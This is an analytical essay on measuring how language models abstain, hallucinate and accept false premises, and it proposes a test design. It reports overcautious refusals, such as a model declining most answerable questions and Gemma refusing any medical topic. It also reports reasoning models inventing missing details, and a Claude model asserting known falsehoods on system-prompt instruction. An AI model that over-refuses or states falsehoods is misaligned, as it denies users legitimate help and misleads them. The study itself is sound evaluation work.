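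All 13 models accepted mixed names more often than model-invented ones (58% versus 24% on average). One passage of the paper has this reversed, as its own table shows. A mixed species name looks like that of a real but obscure species, whereas JetPrintIMIO looks like a parody. The two sets also cover different subjects, so the naming method may not explain the whole gap.

The first column matters because a model can reject every invented name by declining every question. Llama 3.1 8B accepted few mixed names but also declined 83% of questions about real things. The 405B version did better on both counts, as expected from its larger memory, but the 70B version doesn't fit between them. Llama 3.3 70B is the same size as that version but declined far fewer real questions and accepted far more invented names. Later training can evidently change how readily a model answers by a large amount without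 adding parameters.

Caution about real facts also doesn't guarantee caution about invented ones. Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B declined the same share of Wikipedia questions, but Sonnet accepted more than five times as many mixed names. Some of those acceptances were tentative, as the Claude models often expressed doubt while still describing an invented plant as a real species. Google's Gemma models, by contrast, refused to discuss any medicine, real or invented, so a grader would credit them with spotting the invented ones.

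### Questions that no amount of memory would answer

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) cover a much wider range of questions in *AbstentionBench*. They reviewed 82 existing datasets and assembled 20, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. These involve unknown answers, false premises, events after a model's training, matters of opinion, missing details and unclear intentions. For some datasets, they took maths and science problems and deleted everything before the final question, so a model might be asked how many apples are left without being told how many there were at the start.

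Models abstained on nearly all the questions in one set where the answers were unknown, but on almost none in a medical set where details were missing. On average, a model's size had almost no effect on how often it abstained. Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two models trained to reason at length before answering against their original versions, and found that this training cut abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in maths and science, the subjects of that training. The reasoning models sometimes wrote that information was missing, then invented it and gave a definite answer.

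*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also finds that reasoning models register internally that a problem can't be solved but fail to abstain, which isn't a failure of memory. Kirichenko and colleagues raised abstention by describing in the prompt when to abstain. A poor overall score on *AbstentionBench* is therefore weak evidence for Guo and Li's theory, because a model with unlimited storage could score just as poorly.

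The scores are also somewhat noisy. The grader, Llama 3.1 8B, correctly judged 88% of the responses that people had checked, so gaps of a few points between models mean little. The models in the study date from the time of GPT-4o and o1, so the finding about reasoning should be tested again on current models.

### One invented name, several questions

For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) invented over 60,000 terms and entities and asked language models about them. They made the terms by replacing words in real terms with other words or blends of words, so that "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". They made the entities by joining a common pattern to a rarer name, as in "Battle for Wagner". Some questions were about whether the term or entity exists, and others were about its meaning or a date or place connected with it. They counted a reply as a hallucination unless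 the grading model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified it as an abstention.

The table gives hallucination rates for five of the 21 models, on subsets of about 1,000 items each. GPT-OSS ran at its low reasoning setting.

| Model | Terms: does it exist? | Terms: meaning | Terms: date | Entities: does it exist? | Entities: date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 7% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 48% | 77% |
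| GPT-OSS 20B | 4% | 55% | 55% | 5% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 33% | 21% | 22% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 2% | 29% | 33% |

GPT-OSS accepted only 4% of invented terms when asked whether they exist, but gave a date for 55% of them when the question assumed they did. Memory can't explain the difference, because the names and the weights were the same. The model must have had some information that counted against most of these terms, but didn't use it when their existence was assumed. A tester who wants to measure memory should therefore ask neutrally, and use questions that assume the term exists to measure how readily a model accepts a user's false assumptions.

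The high hallucination rates for meanings need careful interpretation, because a model can sometimes infer a plausible meaning from the words in an invented term, though it can't infer a date this way. One invented term is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a model could sensibly explain the term as a skin reaction to the drug. If the model says it is guessing from the words, the reply can count as an abstention, but a plain definition counts as a hallucination.

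An abstention can also contain falsehoods. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that counted as abstentions. Of these, 23 made specific claims about related things, and 11 of the 23 contained something false or invented. A model might correctly deny that a battle took place and then describe another battle that is also invented.

### False premises in real questions and in system cards

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small model that runs on users' own devices. The model invented an answer to 69% of 110 false-premise questions (margin of error about 9 points), compared with roughly 26% for a similar Gemma model and 13% for a Llama model. It declined only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions. On ordinary factual questions, its confidence stayed near 100% almost regardless of whether it was right, so a confidence threshold would have been little use for filtering out wrong answers.

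People also ask questions with false premises in ordinary use. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) uses CREPE, a set of questions that people posted on a Reddit forum for simple explanations. About a quarter rest on a false assumption. The models answered these as fluently as the sound ones. When Qwen2.5-7B was asked directly whether the assumptions were sound, its average score was 0.93 for sound questions and 0.84 for the others. Signals from inside the models separated the two groups better than anything in their output. This is some evidence for the gap discussed earlier between what a model's weights hold and what its answers reveal, although it concerns general knowledge more than random facts.

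Models can be trained to challenge premises, but *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that weak premise checking makes them worse at answering ordinary questions.

Developers describe some of this behaviour in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions. It gives more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score is slightly lower but within the margin of error. The summary also reports that the model follows system prompts telling it to assert things it can identify as false more often than recent Claude models do, if it judges the harm to be low. A test that put false claims in the system prompt would record these responses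 as false acceptances, even though the model has stored the correct information.

The summary gives no figures for either finding. Anthropic's April card for Claude Mythos Preview has a separate section on false premises, but the September card's table of contents lists none, so readers can't judge whether this behaviour is improving just by comparing the same section in successive cards.

### Odd names and near matches

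The choice of non-facts in a test can change which of two models looks better. In the *HalluLens* results, Claude 3 Haiku accepted 69% of mixed names and 10% of model-invented ones, while Qwen2.5-7B accepted 64% and 34%. On a test with nine model-invented names for every mixed one, Haiku would accept about 16% of the names and Qwen 37%. With the proportions reversed, Haiku would accept about 63% and Qwen 61%.

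Researchers often make invented items easy to spot because their studies have purposes other than measuring false acceptance. *MemoReason* (2026) studies how a model's stored knowledge interferes with reading a document, so it needs names that the model can't confuse with real ones. Its instructions specify plausible names that still look clearly invented, and rule out tiny edits of famous names. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which is about transferring beliefs between versions of a model, started with real, fictional and made-up entities and dropped the five that the model couldn't classify correctly. Four of those five were made up. The model's false-acceptance rate on the remaining 47 made-up entities was therefore zero by construction, whereas it would have been about 8% on the original 51. Anyone who reused this list to measure false acceptance would be testing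 with items selected because one model had already classified them correctly.

Characters from existing fiction are a poor substitute for ones invented for the test. A model that gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street has recalled it from its training text. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore separates fictional places, which a model has probably read about, from synthetic ones, which it can't have seen.

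Non-facts can also be recognisable by their style. The unanswerable questions in SelfAware, an older test set, differ from its answerable ones in genre and vocabulary. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* reports that signals from models separate the two groups with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99. (AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random item from one group above a random item from the other, so 0.5 is chance.) On CREPE, where both kinds of question come from the same forum, the best signal reached only about 0.7. Most of the apparent ability to recognise unanswerable questions came from how SelfAware was built.

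Altering a random fact, such as a birthday, avoids this problem because "15 March" and "14 March" are equally plausible to anyone who doesn't know the date. The tester can also control how close the false claim is to the true one by moving the date by a day or by several months, or by swapping the birthdays of two people with similar names.

### Checking that something does not exist

If a tester changes the birth date in a true claim, they can prove that the new claim is false, because a person has only one birth date. The proof is as reliable as the source for the true date. It is much harder to show that an invented name doesn't belong to any real printer, plant or person.

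*HalluLens* checks mixed species names against a database of over 145,000 records and treats any missing name as nonexistent, but biologists have named well over a million species, so a missing name could be real. For businesses and products it uses a web search, which may miss a small bookshop in Hong Kong. Jung and Gonen discard any name that appears in Dolma, a collection of text with more than 2.3 trillion tokens, in any of four capitalization patterns. They acknowledge that real things can be absent from Dolma and that it ends in 2023. A model trained on other text may also have seen a name that Dolma lacks, and OLMo 7B is the only model in their study pretrained on Dolma.

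Mistakenly including real names in a list of invented ones distorts results most for careful models. Suppose that 2% of the names are real and that a model rightly accepts all of those. If it accepts 1% of the truly invented names, its measured acceptance rate will be about 3%, roughly three times the true rate. If it accepts 60% of them, the measured rate will be 60.8%, less than one percentage point too high.

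An invented name that is easy to verify as fake tends to make an easier test. A web search can quickly confirm that nobody is called Rhaela Durcett, one of the names in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, but the name looks invented. An ordinary name like "Maria Lind" would not raise suspicion, but surely belongs to several people. A tester can avoid this trade-off by using a closed list. If a library has issued 10,000 card numbers, every other number is certainly a non-fact, however ordinary it looks. Guo and Li's random 13-digit ID numbers and 15-letter strings work the same way, because the tester knows the complete set of facts.

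An invented name also becomes unreliable as a test once it is published, because later models may train on it. *HalluLens* generates new names for each evaluation, and Jung and Gonen give a procedure for making them. The test also has to be closed-book. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots with web search often abstain, probably because the search finds nothing.

### Calibration depends on the mix

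A tester chooses how many non-facts to include as well as what kind. What follows is derived from Guo and Li's result about shared scores, and nobody has measured it in a language model.

Suppose that a model gives the same high score to all facts and to 5% of non-facts, and scores every other non-fact at 0. If a test contains k non-facts for each fact, the share of high-scoring claims that are true is

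1/(1 + 0.05k)

When the test has equal numbers of facts and non-facts, k is 1 and the share is 95.2%. If the shared score is 0.952, the model is perfectly calibrated on this test. If the test instead has 99 non-facts for every fact, the model still gives each claim the same score, but only 16.8% of the claims it scores at 0.952 are true. The table shows the share for other mixes and other false-acceptance rates.

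| Non-facts per fact | 5% accepted | 1% accepted | 0.1% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 69% | 92% | 99% |
| 99 | 17% | 50% | 91% |
| 364 | 5% | 22% | 73% |

Calibration measured on one mix of true and false claims therefore doesn't carry over to another. Showing that a model's confidence is accurate on equal numbers of each says very little about how accurate it will be where most plausible claims are false.

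Averaging calibration error over all claims can hide overconfidence in the claims the model accepts. With 99 non-facts per fact, the model correctly scores about 94% of all claims at 0. It accepts the other 6% and is overconfident on them by 78 percentage points, but the average calibration error across all claims is only 4.7 points. The tester has to measure calibration separately on the accepted claims.

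Someone who knows both mixes of facts and non-facts can correct the score. A confidence of 0.952 corresponds to odds of 20 to 1. Dividing by 99 gives odds of 20 to 99, or 16.8%. The corrected score matches the share of accepted claims that are true, but true and false claims still get the same score. The correction also assumes that the new non-facts are as hard as the old ones, so that the model still accepts 5% of them. If the test with more non-facts also has more near matches, the share of accepted claims that are true will be even lower. A deployed model's scores may also change during use, because it might give lower scores after a run of strange names in the same conversation.

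### Whether users meet non-facts

People rarely ask about printers that don't exist, so a developer might reasonably object that failures on such questions do users little harm. About a quarter of the CREPE questions have a false premise, which partly answers this objection. But these questions come from a forum where people ask for explanations of things they don't understand, and most everyday requests are not like that.

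Jung and Gonen offer another answer, that invented concepts can stand in for rare real ones, which people do ask about. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and subset, abstention rates on invented concepts had a correlation of 0.755 with those on rare concepts and 0.322 with those on common ones. The finding is useful, but each of the eight models contributes eight of the 64 points, so differences between models in their general tendency to abstain could produce much of the correlation. Also, abstaining on a rare real concept may be a mistake, whereas abstaining on an invented one is always right.

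A third reply is that a question with one right answer and many wrong ones already contains many non-facts, so the test doesn't need invented entities. Asking for a birthday, for example, means asking the model to pick one true claim out of 365. Suppose the model accepts the true date and 5% of the wrong ones, then names one of the accepted dates at random. It has about 19 to choose from and will be right 5% of the time, as in the last row of the table. To be right 95% of the time, it could accept no more than about one wrong date in 3,500. On this reasoning, a false-acceptance rate that looks negligible on an even mix of true and false claims can mean that most answers are wrong.

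The reply is weaker than it looks when a model generates its answer freely. A model that writes a date must split its probability among the 19 candidates, so its answers would vary if asked repeatedly. The calculation also assumes that the model judges all 365 dates before it writes one, which it need not do.

The *PhantomBench* results suggest that a model can be better at rejecting invented terms than at avoiding false answers about them, or the reverse. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 14% of invented terms as real but gave dates for only 1%, while GPT-OSS accepted 4% and gave dates for 55%. The date questions assumed that the terms existed, which accounts for some of the mismatch, but a tester who knew only the acceptance rates would have wrongly expected Llama to give more dates. The rate at which a model accepts false claims as true shouldn't be used to estimate how often it will write a false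 answer.

The reply applies fully when the user supplies the claim. Someone who asks a model to confirm that the Arkansas farm was in Polk County, or to check the dates in a draft biography, is asking for a judgement, and the question could contain any of the 74 wrong counties.

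## A test design that separates abstention, forgetting and confident error

Suppose three models answer the same 100 questions about random facts. Model A gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 20 right and abstains on 80. Model C gets 40 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 40. All three have a net score of 20 (right answers minus wrong answers). Even the full counts don't show how much each model has stored, or whether it can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

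A tester can find out more by making each model answer every question and then ranking the answers by confidence. These results are invented:

| Model | Ordinary run | Right when forced to answer | Right among its 20 most confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 right, 40 wrong | 60 of 100 | 12 |
| B | 20 right, 80 abstentions | 21 of 100 | 20 |
| C | 40 right, 20 wrong, 40 abstentions | 60 of 100 | 18 |

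Model B can recall very few facts, but it can distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't. Model A can recall about three times as many facts, but its confidence doesn't help identify its correct answers, because it is right on 60% of its most confident answers and 60% of all its answers. Model C can recall as much as A, but it withheld 20 correct answers. The other 20 answers it withheld would have been wrong, so abstaining left its net score unchanged.

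If Model B had instead got 60 right when forced to answer, it would be overcautious but able to recall as much as the other two. The rest of the design examines what happened to the facts that a model still misses.

### Free, penalised and forced answers

The tester asks the model the same questions under different instructions, each time in a new conversation. In the free run, the model may say "I don't know" and the prompt doesn't mention scoring. In other runs, the prompt states the scoring rules, with penalties of, say, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. In the forced-answer run, the prompt asks for a best guess and gives the model no way to decline. Comparing the free and forced runs question by question shows which right answers the model withheld.

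Some forced answers will be right by luck. If a share a of them is right and a blind guess has a chance g, the share that the model could really answer is about

k = (a − g)/(1 − g)

The correction hardly matters for birthdays, where g is 1/365, but it matters a great deal for true-or-false questions, where g is 1/2. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models true-or-false logic problems with and without "Unknown" as a third option. With the option, the models chose "Unknown" on 34.5% of the problems, and their average accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. When the researchers reran those problems without the option, the models got about 66% right. Ling and colleagues take this to mean that the models could answer the problems but abstained anyway. By the formula, the models could solve only about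 32% of them and were guessing on the rest.

These problems test reasoning from given statements, and adding "Unknown" to four-option questions had little effect. But using a random word, such as "Cerulean", as the third option produced almost as much abstention as using "Unknown". An extra option can evidently change how often a model abstains without changing what it knows, so the forced run should leave it out.

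The runs with penalties test whether a model can adjust its caution. At a penalty of 3, at least 75% of the answers a model gives should be right. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires models to meet every such threshold, but they often fail to. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varies the penalty without changing the model, and *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reports that the abstention rate in that study barely changed.

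In *I-CALM* (2026), GPT-5 mini answered factual questions for 1 point per right answer, −1 per wrong answer and 0.4 per abstention, and 41.8% of its answers were wrong. Raising the penalty to 100 points barely changed that share, at 42.5%, even though answering was then worthwhile only above 99% confidence. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 points cut the share to 28.5%, although a model that maximised its score would then have declined every question.

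A model whose abstention rate barely changes with the penalty may still give useful estimates of its own accuracy. In the study where abstention rates were nearly flat, applying a threshold afterwards to the models' stated confidence improved their scores. The tester should therefore also ask for a confidence figure and apply the thresholds to it.

### Paraphrases and repeated samples

The tester asks each question several times, with random sampling switched on, to tell a guess from an answer the model gives consistently. Calderon and colleagues took eight answers per question and counted a question as correct if more than half of the gradable answers were right. A model that gives a particular wrong date half the time will give it in all eight answers in only about one of every 256 sets of eight.

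The consistency of the model's right answers can set the threshold for a confident error. If the model typically repeats a true birthday in at least seven of eight answers, a wrong date that it repeats as often counts as a confident error. A stable wrong date might still be a default, such as 1 January for anyone the model doesn't recognize. Asking for the birthdays of a few invented people would reveal such a default.

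Each question also needs at least two wordings. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests and found no significant effect of wording, but rewording sharply increased errors in the fact-injection experiments by Wang and colleagues. The results probably differ because facts from Wikipedia appear in training text in many forms, while each injected fact appeared in only two. Wording should matter most for facts that appear in few forms in a model's training text, including many rare ones.

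### Facts that a model has stored but doesn't produce

If a model misses a question even when forced to answer, its weights may still hold the fact. The tester can give the model a hint or more time to reason. A researcher with access to the weights can also look for the answer in the model's internal activity.

Calderon and colleagues used a Wikipedia passage as the hint, and their results show why a tester should group facts by frequency. They used page views as a stand-in for frequency and compared the least-viewed fifth of pages with the most-viewed fifth. By the passage test, Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts on the rare pages and 99.5% of those on the popular ones. Without reasoning, it recalled 63.3% of the stored rare facts and 84.6% of the stored popular ones. Most of its weakness on rare facts was therefore a failure of recall. Storage could well be the main problem for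 a fact like a stranger's birthday, however, which is far less prominent than even a little-viewed Wikipedia page.

By reasoning before answering, models optimised for reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. Reasoning recovered at most 20% of the facts that failed the passage test. Even with reasoning, the strongest models couldn't recall 11–12% of all the facts.

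Reasoning helps models answer questions like "Where did Oasis play their first show?", even though there are no steps to work through. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in three models whose reasoning they could switch on and off. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with this filler, so some of the gain comes from extra computation alone. Filler beyond about 2,000 tokens brought no further gain.

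The content of the reasoning also matters. The researchers took related facts from the model's reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest as a hint with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain from reasoning. But when the model had invented some of these facts, its final answer was more likely to be wrong. Long reasoning may therefore recover stored facts and create new errors in the same run, so testers should report results with and without it.

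Gekhman and colleagues also counted how often at least one of up to 100 attempts was right. Reasoning raised this figure for every model, and nearly doubled it in some cases. Random guessing can also raise it when there are few possible answers. With 100 random guesses, a model would name the right one of Arkansas's 75 counties 74% of the time, and the right birthday 24% of the time. The researchers limited the effect of guessing by using questions with many possible answers. A tester should count a fact as stored only if the model succeeds more often than it does on similar facts that were not in its training data.

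A model's internal activity can reveal still more about what it knows. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers per question from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using about 1,700 questions such as who someone's spouse is. If the right answer never came up, they added it to the list by hand. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on other questions to judge from the model's internal activity whether an answer was correct, and measured how often it ranked right answers above wrong ones. On this measure, the probe outperformed the best score based on the model's output by a relative 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

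This is strong evidence that outputs understate what the weights hold, but ranking an answer first takes less information than recalling it. The earlier judge with 5 bits per birthday accepts the true date and one in 32 of the others, so it would reject all of 20 random wrong dates about half the time, though storing a birthday outright takes 8.5 bits. The wrong answers in the probe's test were harder to reject because they came from the model itself. Even so, the probe's success shows only that the weights hold some information about a fact, which may not be enough to recall it.

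Probes also do badly on the errors that matter most here. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) had models complete sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". They then blocked each model's access to the subject's name and measured how much the output changed. A large change meant the model relied on something it had learned about the subject, such as Obama's link with Chicago, even if the answer was wrong.

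For Llama 3 8B, error-detection methods had an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69 on wrong answers of this kind (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.86 to 0.93 on other wrong answers. After training to refuse, the model refused in only 33% of these cases, compared with 82% of the others. These hard-to-detect errors made up 16% of all errors and were far more common for popular subjects than for obscure ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal signals mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether its answer is true. Testers therefore can't rely on a probe alone to identify confident errors.

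### Matched false claims

For each fact, the protocol includes two neutral true-or-false questions, one about the true claim and one about a false version, such as a birthday moved by three months. The answers give both recall and a false-acceptance rate for the same people. Without the false claims, a model that agrees with everything would seem to recognise every fact.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) uses a similar pairing for multiple-choice questions. Each question appears once with the right option and once with a wrong option in its place, and both versions let the model abstain. A model that abstains when the right option is there has been too cautious, and one that picks an option when the right one is missing has accepted a false answer. The researchers gave eight models both versions of 194 questions three times, which produced 9,312 responses. The same design would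 work for birthdays, with five dates to choose from.

If the tester also uses probes, altered facts are safer than claims about invented people. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that common probes sort statements into true and false and can't handle statements with no definite truth value. A claim about the birthday of someone who doesn't exist may be one of these.

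### Injected facts at rising loads

Researchers who control training can inject random facts, as Wang and colleagues did, and withhold a matching set as controls. Repeating the whole protocol at each memory load would show what replaces correct answers as memory fills, which the scoring in the original experiments could not.

If the model can detect which facts it has lost, abstentions in the free run should rise with the load. If it can't, wrong answers should rise instead, and repeated samples would show whether those answers vary or stay the same. For the true-or-false questions, Guo and Li's theory predicts that a model trained to minimise log-loss on such claims should keep accepting true ones but accept more false ones as the load rises. If the model mostly rejected true claims instead, that would indicate forgetting. Researchers should repeat the highest loads with longer training,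 because a model that hasn't finished learning could produce the same results as one that has reached its memory limit.

### Reading the results together

The table maps patterns of results to their likely causes. "Controls" are similar facts that the model never saw.

| Diagnosis | Free run | Forced run, repeated | With hints or reasoning | True and false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Abstains | Right most times | Right | Tells them apart |
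| Stored but not recalled | Abstains or answers wrongly | Mostly wrong | Right more often than on controls | Often tells them apart |
| Forgotten (the fact was in the training data) | Abstains or answers wrongly | Little or no better than on controls | Little or no better than on controls | Tells them apart poorly or not at all |
| Never learned (the fact was not in the training data) | Abstains or answers wrongly | Same as on controls | Same as on controls | Can't tell them apart |
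| Confidently wrong | Gives a false answer | Repeats the same false answer | May or may not correct it | Accepts the false claim as readily as true ones |

One question can get two labels, because "confidently wrong" describes an answer while the other labels describe what happened to a fact. For example, a model may have forgotten Maria Lind's birthday and also confidently answer 15 March, which is wrong.

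The test leaves several cases ambiguous. Without the training data, it can't reliably distinguish forgotten facts from ones the model never learned, although forgetting is the more likely explanation if a fact appears often on the web. A refusal on privacy grounds can look like ignorance, so the questions should avoid sensitive details. A stable wrong answer may be accurate recall of a false statement in the training text.

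Single facts are often impossible to classify. If a model gives the right birthday in two of eight attempts, it may have a weak trace of the date, but across thousands of questions, lucky guesses will sometimes produce the same score. Groups of facts are easier to judge. If a model that is forced to answer gets 6% of 5,000 injected facts right, and only 0.3% of 5,000 controls, its weights clearly hold information about some of the injected facts, even if nobody can tell which ones.

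Calling a fact forgotten requires evidence that it was in the training data and that the model does little or no better on it than on controls, even when given hints, allowed to reason and offered a choice between claims. A better probe might still find some trace of the fact. For commercial models, "not recovered" is more accurate than "forgotten".

### A curve instead of a single score

The results should show how the share of answers that are wrong (*risk*) changes with the share of questions the model answers (*coverage*). Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* why one score can't replace the pair. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives fewer wrong answers, and the second gives more correct ones. But if the second model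 answered only the 5% of questions it was surest of, it might also get 99% right.

To draw the curve, the tester ranks the forced answers by confidence, keeps the top 5%, 10% and so on, and calculates the risk at each step. For the three models at the start, the invented results give two points on each curve:

| Coverage | Risk for A | Risk for B | Risk for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 0% | 10% |
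| 100% | 40% | 79% | 40% |

Model B is the best choice for someone who wants a few reliable answers and the worst for someone who wants an answer every time. Some researchers summarise a curve by the area under it, but that would not show that the curves cross.

A model trained to abstain by itself gives only one point in its ordinary run. The fair comparison is with another model's risk at the same coverage. Zhang and colleagues show that such a comparison can also reveal why one method does better. They count the errors left after training as

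errors before − net corrections − wrong answers withheld

where net corrections are wrong answers put right minus right answers spoiled. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it corrects a net 5 answers and abstains on 40 questions, 25 of which it would originally have got wrong. It then has 40 − 5 − 25 = 10 errors among 60 answers, a risk of 17%.

They applied this to the ternary-reward training of Wei and colleagues, using three models and three sets of factual questions. The original models had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions on which the trained models abstained. The researchers then withheld the original models' answers when their meaning varied too much across repeated samples. At the same coverage, 84.6% of the withheld answers were wrong. The trained models still had lower risk, but only because they answered more accurately. A tester who looked only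 at their error rates could have credited them with better judgement about when to abstain.

Every point needs a confidence interval. With 100 questions, the 95% interval for a net score of 20 runs from about 1 to 39 for Model A, 12 to 28 for B and 5 to 35 for C. The low-coverage end of a curve is especially uncertain. In a test of 1,000 questions, 5% coverage leaves 50 answers, and a model that gets all 50 right could still have a true error rate of nearly 6%. The tester can calculate intervals for the whole curve by repeatedly drawing a random set of questions from the test, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the curve each time. All the samples and paraphrases of a question have to be drawn together because they aren't independent.

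### How many false claims to test

If a model's false-acceptance rate is p, it rejects all n independent non-facts in a test with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A tester who finds no acceptances in 300 non-facts can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, if the model accepts none of n non-facts, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n.

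A few acceptances raise the number of non-facts needed for the same claim:

| False acceptances found | Non-facts needed to bound the rate at 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

The tester has to choose the number of claims in advance, because adding claims after each failure until the result looks good produces limits that are too low. The required number applies to each group separately, so a tester who wants a 1% limit for near matches, random dates and invented people needs at least 300 of each.

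It is better to test one false date for each of 300 people than ten for each of 30, because claims about the same person are not independent. If the model's errors about the same person have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 claims about 30 people carry about as much information as 55 independent claims, and a run with no errors supports an upper limit of only about 5% on the error rate.

Very low rates take many trials to confirm. As calculated earlier, a model that judges every possible date can accept at most one false date in 36,500 if it is to answer no more than 1% of questions about strangers. Confirming that rate directly would take about 110,000 false claims, with none accepted. Testing the 1% limit that matters to users takes far fewer questions, because it only requires asking for 300 strangers' birthdays and counting how often the model names a date.

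### Testing with search

Guo and Li note that memory is no longer the limiting factor when a model can use outside information. A model with search should therefore be tested and scored separately. Search must be off during the closed-book runs, and the tester should confirm this in the product's logs where possible.

The remaining test is whether the model searches when it needs to. The tester can repeat the questions with search available, record each search and compare the results with the closed-book forced run. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right without search. With search available, it looks up 380 of the 400 it missed and 120 of the 600 it got right. It therefore fails to search on 5% of the questions where it needs to, and searches unnecessarily on 20% of the others.

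A needless search wastes a little time and money, while skipping a needed one can produce a false answer. A model can avoid the second error by searching every time, which takes no memory. To answer known questions directly, it must recognise them, and that uses the same kind of information as deciding when to abstain.

The tester should score separately whether the model searched, found the right document and read it correctly. Some questions should have no answer in the documents, and some should lead to a document with a false answer. A fixed collection of documents is better than the live web, because web pages change and might include the test's answers.

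### Private questions and cost

Once a test matters, developers have a reason to train on its questions or tune a model to its scoring. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* describes an experiment in which models that were each trained for a single penalty did better at high penalties than models that relied on an outside threshold. A developer who knew that a test always used a penalty of 3 could tune a model for it. To make this harder, the tester can choose penalties at random, vary the wording and compare the penalised runs with the free run.

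Injected facts, altered claims and invented names are easy to replace, so a tester can use new ones for each evaluation. Questions about real people are harder to replace, so they need to stay private. Sending them to a commercial model still reveals them to its developer, so a tester should retire them after a few uses unless the developer agrees not to keep them.

Calderon and colleagues put the cost of a full run at about $500 per frontier model. Their design uses around 344,000 responses, so each costs about 0.15 cents. The behavioural part of the protocol can be smaller. With 1,000 facts, five instructions, two wordings and eight samples, it takes 80,000 responses, plus those for hints and true-or-false claims. Probes need more responses and access to the weights. For *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues took 1,000 samples per question, or 1.7 million responses per model.

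A tester can save money by asking every question once under each instruction and repeating only some of them. The repeats must include a random sample of the questions the model got right, as well as questions it missed. Some misses are bad luck, so if only missed questions were repeated, the model would seem to improve on the second try.
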